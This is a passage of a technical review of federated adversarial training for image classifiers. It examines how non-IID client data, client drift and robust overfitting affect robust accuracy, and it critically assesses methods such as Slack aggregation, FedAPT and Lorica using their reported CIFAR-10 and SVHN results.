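If unequal data cause most of the loss, making the data more equal should help. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, gave every client a balanced sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images per class in addition to its own data. In the most extreme split, with ten clients and one class each, natural accuracy rose from 10.97% to 67.42%. The shared sample made up at least half of each client's data, which brought the setup much closer to centralised training. This method also requires images that nobody needs to keep private.

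The robust accuracies in this study are not reliable. They come mostly from single-step FGSM attacks, and Dang and colleagues added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt a perturbation computed without that noise. With ten clients and an IID split, they report 66.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 77% under PGD, but true robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy on the same images.

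Dang and colleagues' comparison with CalFAT is unfair for a different reason. They reported 68.52% natural accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with shared images, compared with 64.69% for CalFAT, but the CalFAT result came from the small convolutional network trained without shared images. CalFAT had reached 76.73% with a ResNet-18.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives each client its own model to account for differences between clients. Each client freezes the weights of a large pre-trained network and trains a small addition to it, whose weights the server combines, and a final classifier that stays with the client. On CIFAR-10 with a single learner, this kind of addition raised the robust accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 59.02% to 62.10%, while training 1.04 million weights instead of 84.84 million. On a ResNet-18 it lowered robust accuracy from 54.36% to 46.73%, so the approach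 seems to depend on a large pre-trained network.

The accuracy of personal models is not comparable with that of a shared model. In the early multi-client experiments of Qi and colleagues, each client's test images had the same mix of classes as its training images. If 90% of a client's images were cats, its model could score 90% by always answering "cat", and no perturbation would change that answer. To be comparable, a centralised control would have to be tested on the same skewed test sets, one for each client.

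### Federated tests at more than one budget

All the accuracies above come from a single test budget per dataset, so they cannot show whether federated networks lose more accuracy than centralised ones when attacks exceed the training budget. Two studies varied the test budget.

*FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP, a pre-trained network that matches images with text. The clients froze CLIP's weights and trained prompts, short sequences of vectors added to the network's inputs. Each client had ten classes that no other client had, so it could generate attacks only towards those ten. FedAPT counters this with a running average of the clients' label representations, which gives each client information about the classes it lacks without sending any images.

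Zhai and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255, then attacked them on other datasets using 100-step PGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. All methods lost accuracy as the attack budget grew. FedAPT beat the strongest competing federated method by an average of 7.61, 7.41 and 5.47 points at the three budgets, so it kept most of its lead even at three times the training budget. The tests did not include a centralised control.

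In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet classes per client from 5 to all 1,000, using a single perturbation budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy rose as clients received more classes. FedAPT's lead shrank from 8.75 points with ten classes per client to 0.7 with 100, and with all 1,000 it did about as well as two simpler methods or slightly worse. These results agree with the CIFAR-10 evidence that unequal data cause most of the loss, but with only one budget they cannot show how that loss changes with the test budget.

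The other study is *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Its clients exchange attacked versions of public images, so that each trains against attacks made on other clients' networks. Luo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and tested them at 8/255 and 16/255, but their tables do not separate the two budgets. They again had no centralised control, and they used only black-box attacks, which an attacker computes on a different network. When classes were almost completely separated between clients, their method's robust accuracy was about 71% under ten-step PGD, no lower than on IID data. White-box tests in other studies show large losses in robust accuracy under much milder skew.

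A theorem in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) suggests how black-box tests might miss such losses. In its setting, a malicious client attacks an image using its own network and passes the result to another client. The two networks' losses on that image can differ by at most an amount that depends on how much the clients' class mixes differ. Attacks may therefore transfer less well between clients with unequal data, which would make the victim look more robust than it is. The theorem does not prove that this happens, because a high upper bound allows a large difference without requiring one.

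The black-box assumption is reasonable if clients use personal models, but too optimistic if they all use the shared network, because a malicious client then has nearly the same weights as the other clients and can use them to run a white-box attack.

Shah and colleagues' centralised, IID and non-IID networks are the right controls for a direct test at several budgets, so such a test would take little extra work. An experimenter could attack networks like these at every budget from 0 to 16/255 and compare the full accuracy curves, since the size of the drop alone can mislead.

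## Why robust accuracy declines late in federated training

Robust test accuracy can also peak and then fall in federated adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues measured large falls in 2023 and attributed them to client drift, which they argue local attacks make worse. The journal version, *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025), keeps this explanation and extends the method to groups in which only some clients train adversarially. The falls look like robust overfitting on a learning curve, but a shared network that has not memorised the clients' images may still lose accuracy because averaging undoes what the clients have learned.

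### The size of the decline

Zhu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among five clients in the same way as Shah and colleagues, so two classes made up 92% of each client's 10,000 images. The clients trained the same small network, Network-in-Network, against ten-step PGD for 100 rounds of ten local epochs each. Each client therefore trained on its data for 1,000 epochs, five times as many as the 200 that Rice and colleagues used.

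They repeated this with three training budgets, and did the same on SVHN with another small network and two local epochs per round. The table shows how many percentage points robust test accuracy fell from its best value to its last.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | 4.65 |
| 2/255 | 6.33 | 5.63 |
| 4/255 | 11.16 | 6.43 |
| 8/255 | 13.06 | – |

Zhu and colleagues tested all the networks for each dataset against an attack of the same strength, whereas the centralised experiments changed the training and test budgets together. However, Zhu and colleagues do not report that strength or the peak accuracies. If they tested at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 probably had a low peak, since a centralised ResNet-18 trained at that budget scored only 19% in Sridhar and colleagues' grid. A drop of 6.33 points from such a peak would be a third of the network's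 robustness.

The drop of 13.06 points is larger than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues measured in centralised training, but the difference does not measure the effect of federation, because the federated network was also much smaller, used skewed data and was trained on each image far more often. Because the clients' data differ, its accuracy may also fluctuate more from round to round, which would inflate the measured peak.

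The two networks also had different peak robust accuracies. For the federated network trained at 8/255, Zhu and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 32.58% under 20-step PGD without naming the round. This figure is probably from the best round, because if it were from the last, a drop of 13.06 points would imply a peak of about 45.6%, well above the 38.18% of their centralised network. On that reading, the federated network fell from about 33% to 20%, losing two fifths of its peak accuracy, while the network of Rice and colleagues lost a seventh.

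Zhu and colleagues plotted a centralised run of their own, which is a better control, and they describe the late fall in robust accuracy in federated training as dramatic by comparison. But they don't report how long the centralised run was or how far its robust accuracy fell from its best point to its last. The two runs differ in the mix of classes each learner sees as well as in how the data is divided.

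### How local attacks could increase drift

Suppose one client has mostly images of cats and dogs. After some local training, its network is strongly biased towards predicting these two classes. PGD searches for the perturbation that most raises this network's loss, so it will often make cats look like dogs to the network, and vice versa. The network learns to resist these perturbations, while the network of a client with mostly ships and trucks learns to resist quite different ones. Each network's next attacks reflect its new bias, so the networks diverge more than they would if trained on unaltered images. A larger budget allows larger perturbations and should strengthen the effect.

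Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with two clients and artificial points in a plane, where attacks on local data made a client's decision boundary more biased towards its own points. For image classifiers, they measured drift as the average distance between the clients' weights and the shared weights:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\theta_k-\theta_s\|_2$$

Here θ_k is the weights that client k returns and θ_s is the server's average. Drift increased with the training budget on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In the CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, drift roughly doubled, from 11.56 in round 10 to 23.49 in round 100.

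This distance is an imperfect measure of disagreement. If all the weights grow during training, the distance can grow too, even if the clients' predictions differ no more than before. Growing drift also does not rule out overfitting, because clients that memorise different images change their weights in different ways, and this could cause the drift.

Other researchers also emphasise unequal data but differ on the role of attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute the instability that CalFAT addresses to the skewed labels themselves. *FedCART* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also starts from differences between clients, and adds that existing methods usually assume classes are balanced across all clients combined.

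### Slack aggregation

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues changes only how the server averages. Each round works as follows:

1. Every client trains adversarially on its own data and returns its weights and its adversarial training loss.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data and sorts the results.
3. It multiplies the influence of the clients with the lowest values by (1 + α)/(1 − α), where α sets the strength of the method.
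4. It rescales all the clients' shares so that they add up to 1, then averages the weights.

On CIFAR-10 they favoured one client of five and set α to 1/6, which made that client's share 1.4 times that of each other client. The favoured client's share rose from 20% to 25.9%, and each of the others fell to 18.5%. The favoured client changed from round to round, and all five were favoured about equally often.

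The reasoning is that a high adversarial loss indicates a client whose attacks have pushed it far from the others. The reweighted loss is a lower bound on the original one, and Zhu and colleagues prove convergence with a bound on the squared gradient that shrinks by a factor. This factor is 0.9 when one client of five is favoured and α = 1/6.

That result is weaker than it looks. Before rescaling, the clients' shares sum to (1 + α)/5 + 4(1 − α)/5, which is also 0.9. Multiplying the ordinary loss by 0.9 would shrink its squared gradient even more without making the network any easier to train. A second theorem covers federated averaging, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and, as they acknowledge, does not prove that slack always speeds up convergence. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

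The table gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order, for CIFAR-10 with five clients. FedProx penalises each client for moving away from the round's starting weights. Scaffold corrects each client's updates for the estimated difference between that client's gradients and the average across clients.

| Method | Uneven split | Even split |
|---|---|---|
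| Plain averaging | 57.45% / 32.58% / 29.20% | 69.35% / 37.43% / 33.96% |
| Plain averaging with slack | 63.44% / 37.17% / 32.36% | 67.43% / 42.78% / 36.20% |
| FedProx | 60.44% / 33.84% / 30.02% | 66.91% / 37.14% / 32.68% |
| FedProx with slack | 62.51% / 36.75% / 31.98% | 68.31% / 42.41% / 35.97% |
| Scaffold | 62.81% / 34.13% / 30.95% | 68.27% / 39.33% / 35.30% |
| Scaffold with slack | 64.12% / 37.35% / 33.32% | 71.36% / 43.83% / 35.47% |

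Slack raised robust accuracy in every pairing, but PGD overstates the improvement. On uneven data with plain averaging, the gain averaged 4.6 points under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack over repeated runs. With Scaffold on even data, the gain was 4.5 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack.

The method also raised accuracy under PGD attack by 3.5 points when the clients trained with TRADES instead of plain PGD, and by 2.6 points when they trained with MART. It added about 2 points on a collection of celebrity photographs divided among 455 clients.

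These figures don't show how much slack reduces the late decline in robust accuracy. Zhu and colleagues say the decline in the curves is less obvious with slack, but they don't report the size of the drop from the best round to the last. If the listed accuracies come from the best rounds, the gains are improvements in peak accuracy.

### Reversing the weights

As a control, Zhu and colleagues reduced the influence of the client with the lowest loss instead of increasing it. The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under the C&W attack, both on uneven data. A relative weight of 1 is plain averaging.

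| Relative weight of the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 63.44% / 33.99% | 90.60% / 70.51% |
| 1.2 | 62.26% / 33.31% | 91.25% / 69.79% |
| 1.0 | 57.45% / 30.52% | 91.24% / 67.89% |
| 0.8 | 50.45% / 26.62% | 90.03% / 64.32% |
| 0.6 | 40.47% / 23.19% | 89.46% / 58.96% |

Robust accuracy rises steadily with the weight of the lowest-loss client, so unequal weighting alone does not explain the benefit. Reversing the weights also increased drift and made the late decline worse. On CIFAR-10, however, natural accuracy fell by 17 points between weights of 1.0 and 0.6, so the reversal damaged the network in general. The effect on SVHN was more specific to robustness, since natural accuracy fell by less than 2 points and robust accuracy by almost 9.

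In federated training without attacks, favouring the lowest-loss client lowered natural accuracy. This second control supports the claim that slack corrects a problem caused by adversarial training. That problem may be drift, but it could also be robust overfitting, because slack gives less influence to clients whose images are currently hard to fit, and reducing the influence of hard images limits robust overfitting in centralised training. However, the favoured client changes regularly, so the method does not keep favouring whichever client has the easiest classes, which makes a simple version of the overfitting explanation unlikely.

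### Less drift does not reliably mean more robustness

The measurements on uneven CIFAR-10 data do not show that methods with less drift produce more robust networks, which we would expect if drift caused the loss of robustness.

| Method | Drift, round 10 | Drift, round 50 | Drift, round 100 | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.56 | 19.22 | 23.49 | 32.58% |
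| Plain averaging with slack | 12.21 | 17.68 | 21.86 | 37.17% |
| FedProx | 4.71 | 7.83 | 12.61 | 33.84% |
| FedProx with slack | 5.89 | 6.87 | 10.81 | 36.75% |

FedProx nearly halved the final drift but added only 1.3 points of robust accuracy, whereas Slack added 4.6 points while reducing the final drift by 7%. When the clients also held different numbers of images, from 6,000 to 13,000, the final drift under plain averaging rose to 28.53, but robust accuracy was about a point lower, at 31.50%.

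Zhu and colleagues reply that the rising trend in drift matters, not its level. This fits the results for slack somewhat better, since drift grew by a factor of 2.0 under plain averaging and 1.8 with slack between rounds 10 and 100. But it grew by a factor of 2.7 under FedProx over the same rounds, and the FedProx network was still slightly more robust than the one trained with plain averaging.

Making the FedProx penalty ten times stronger on SVHN lowered robust accuracy from 68.44% to 67.15%, although it should have kept the clients' weights closer together. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty that strong may slow training. Drift may still contribute to the decline, but the distance between weights does not predict how robust the shared network will be.

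### Overfitting or failed averaging

The drop in robust accuracy grows with the perturbation budget used in training, but this does not show whether client drift or robust overfitting is the cause. Robust overfitting also gets worse in centralised training, where there is no client drift, as the budget rises to about 10/255.

Robust accuracy on training images would distinguish the two explanations if researchers measured it both before and after averaging. Testing each client's network just before averaging shows whether local training works. Testing the shared network on all clients' training images shows whether averaging preserves what the clients learned. The table gives the late trend in robust accuracy that each cause would produce on its own.

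| Cause of the decline | Clients' networks, own training images | Shared network, all training images | Shared network, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Averaging undoes local learning | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Local training fails | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Zhu and colleagues plot test accuracy, drift and the variance of the clients' gradients, and they track the training loss to check their theorems. They report robust training accuracy as a single number per client, not as a curve over rounds. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, these numbers ranged from 59.35% to 80.37% and averaged 72%, while the shared network's robust test accuracy was about 33%.

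A gap of 39 points would be similar to the gaps of 41 or 42 points late in centralised training. Zhu and colleagues do not make clear whether the 72% describes the shared network or each client's own. If it describes the shared network, that network has fitted the clients' attacked images far better than test images, as in ordinary robust overfitting. A client's own network has an easier task on its own images, because choosing at random between the two main classes would already give about 46% accuracy. If the 72% describes these networks, part of the gap could come from comparing a task with mostly two classes to one with ten.

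Their SVHN experiment avoids this problem by holding out some of each client's images, so that the training and test images have a similar mix of classes. Under plain averaging, robust accuracy was 12.7 to 21.6 points lower on the held-out images than on the training images, with an average gap of 16.7. Slack reduced the average gap to 15.9. These gaps are evidence of overfitting, but they are also single measurements, so they do not establish that robust accuracy declines late in training.

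Ding, An and colleagues likewise found on SVHN that slack reduced the train-test gap, and they report a larger gap when clients' data differed more. They compared the size of the gap but not its growth after the best round.

Differences between clients' data are a weaker explanation for the results on even splits, where every client has the same mix of classes. Slack still improved robust accuracy under PGD by 4.5 to 5.4 points on these splits, more than on uneven data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training drives the clients' networks towards robust overfitting in different directions, so the networks differ even when their data are alike. They refer to independently initialised networks, but in federated averaging all clients start each round from the same weights. Random differences between the clients' images and training steps could still make the networks diverge.

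In this explanation, overfitting is a cause of drift. The explanation also weakens the claim that skewed data are essential, but it remains a conjecture because the even-split results are single accuracies with no learning curves.

Zhu and colleagues describe a general decline in the federated network's performance, especially in robust accuracy, which implies that natural accuracy also fell somewhat. Robust overfitting alone would not explain a fall in both, because natural accuracy usually held steady or improved in the centralised CIFAR-10 experiments while robust accuracy declined. This favours failed averaging as an explanation. On uneven data, the most likely explanation is that clients overfit their own images and that averaging their diverging networks causes a further loss.

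### How federation might worsen or reduce overfitting

In federated training, each client's network learns from fewer images between averaging rounds. A client in the five-way split trains on 10,000 images, and one of 50 equal clients would have 1,000. A network can memorise a small set more easily, and ten local epochs give it time to do so before the server averages the models. *Pre-trained Model Guided Mixture Knowledge Distillation for Adversarial Federated Learning* (2025) also treats overfitting to local optima as a central problem. Its method combines guidance from a pre-trained teacher with the kind of consistency penalty that Zhang and colleagues use in DBFAT.

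Reducing local training to one epoch per round made the decline milder but did not remove it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 32.58% to 33.18%. Fewer local epochs leave less time for drift, but if the number of rounds stays at 100, they also reduce the passes over each image from 1,000 to 100. The milder decline could therefore come from less drift or from fewer passes.

Averaging might also protect against overfitting, because it resembles the weight averaging that reduces robust overfitting in centralised training. Suppose one of five equal clients changes a weight in order to memorise an image, and the other four leave it alone. The average keeps only a fifth of the change. The client can repeat the change in the next round, however, because training continues from the average. If it pushes the weight all the way to the same value every time, the distance still to go shrinks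 by a factor of 0.8 per round:

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11, \qquad 0.8^{20}\approx 0.01$$

The shared network has made 89% of the change after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. With 50 clients, each round leaves 98% of the remaining change still to be made, so 13% would remain even after 100 rounds. In this simple model, averaging delays memorisation, and the delay is longer with more clients. Averaging prevents memorisation only if the other clients' updates push the weight back.

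Experiments with more clients don't settle whether smaller local datasets reduce robust accuracy. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 31.24% with 10 clients and between 32.67% and 32.98% with 20, 25 or 50, although each client had fewer images. But the splitting rule also makes the clients' data more alike as clients are added, as in the SVHN experiments of Ding, An and colleagues, and this could have offset any harm from smaller local datasets.

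Even splits allow a cleaner comparison with centralised training, which reached 38.18% under PGD and 34.48% under AutoAttack. Plain averaging had higher natural accuracy but was 0.8 points less robust under PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack, while Scaffold was 1.2 and 0.8 points more robust. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging was 2.2 points below centralised training under PGD, and Scaffold was 2.1 points above it. These results, from Zhu and colleagues, only partly support their conclusion that federated training did better and their suggestion that dividing the task helps it find a more robust solution.

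Averaging therefore does not consistently improve robust accuracy on even splits, and the outcome depends on how the clients' updates are corrected. Testing whether averaging delays the late decline would require comparing the drop from best to last robust accuracy in centralised and even-split runs of the same network, with the same number of passes over each image.
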